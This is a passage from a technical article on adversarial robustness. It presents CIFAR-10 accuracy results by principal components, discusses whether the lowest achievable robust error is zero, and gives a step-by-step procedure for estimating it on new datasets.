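| Components kept | Share of the variation | Ordinary test accuracy | Certified robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
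| all | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The components after the first 512 contain very little of the variation, yet an ordinary network classifies most images correctly from them alone. A robust network cannot use them, because small perturbations can erase the information. It has to rely on components with larger variation, and even an ordinary network generalizes poorly from the first 16 of these. CIFAR-10 therefore resembles the construction with 23 coordinates, though in a much milder form.

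Given these experiments, a lack of data explains the shortfall better than the lack of a robust classifier in the class, but they do not establish that the lowest robust error is zero. If it were 5%, accuracy would also rise with more data until it levelled off at 95%, and current accuracies are too low to rule this out. According to Prach and Lampert, a 2024 study by Bartoldson and others of ℓ∞ perturbations concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with current techniques would take an unreasonable amount of computation, far more than training the large language models of the time.

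### Judging the assumption on a new dataset

The studies above suggest a procedure for estimating the lowest robust error on other data:

1. **Define the perturbation set and check that it preserves labels.** Ask people to label perturbed examples, including ones designed to resemble another class. For text or tables, list the changes the adversary can actually make, because distance alone can mislead when, for example, a table records ages in whole years.
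2. **Estimate the label noise.** Have several people label a random sample independently. For each example, find the share of people who disagree with the most common label. If the dataset's labels come from single annotators like these, the average share estimates a lower limit on the error of every classifier. For example, if 5% of images split the annotators 60 to 40 and they agree on the rest, the limit is 2%.
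3. **Count the conflicts.** Find all pairs of differently labelled examples that the adversary can turn into the same input. Use a matching for two classes and the linear program for more. Keep duplicates and doubtful images in the data, and report separately how the result changes without them.
4. **Repeat the count with shuffled labels.** If shuffled labels produce no conflicts either, the absence of conflicts in the original data is not evidence for the assumption at that radius.
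5. **Repeat it on samples of increasing size.** If the lowest robust error rises with the sample size, as it does for the three MNIST digits, the full dataset probably still underestimates it.
6. **Find an upper limit for the chosen class.** For halfspaces without label noise, RERM can find a robust solution directly if one exists. For neural networks, train with a method that allows certification. In both cases, measure the certified robust error on examples that played no part in training or in choosing the model.

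The result is a range for the lowest robust error R\*, which does not have to be exactly zero. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound gives a learner almost the realizable guarantee whenever R\* is at most about (d + log(1/δ))/n. If d = 10 and n = 10,000, this threshold is 0.1%, ignoring the confidence term, so the few conflicting images in SVHN would make no practical difference. For a network class that can fit any labelling of its training images, d is at least n and the threshold is above 100%. Neither guarantee is then informative, even if the dataset satisfies the assumption exactly.
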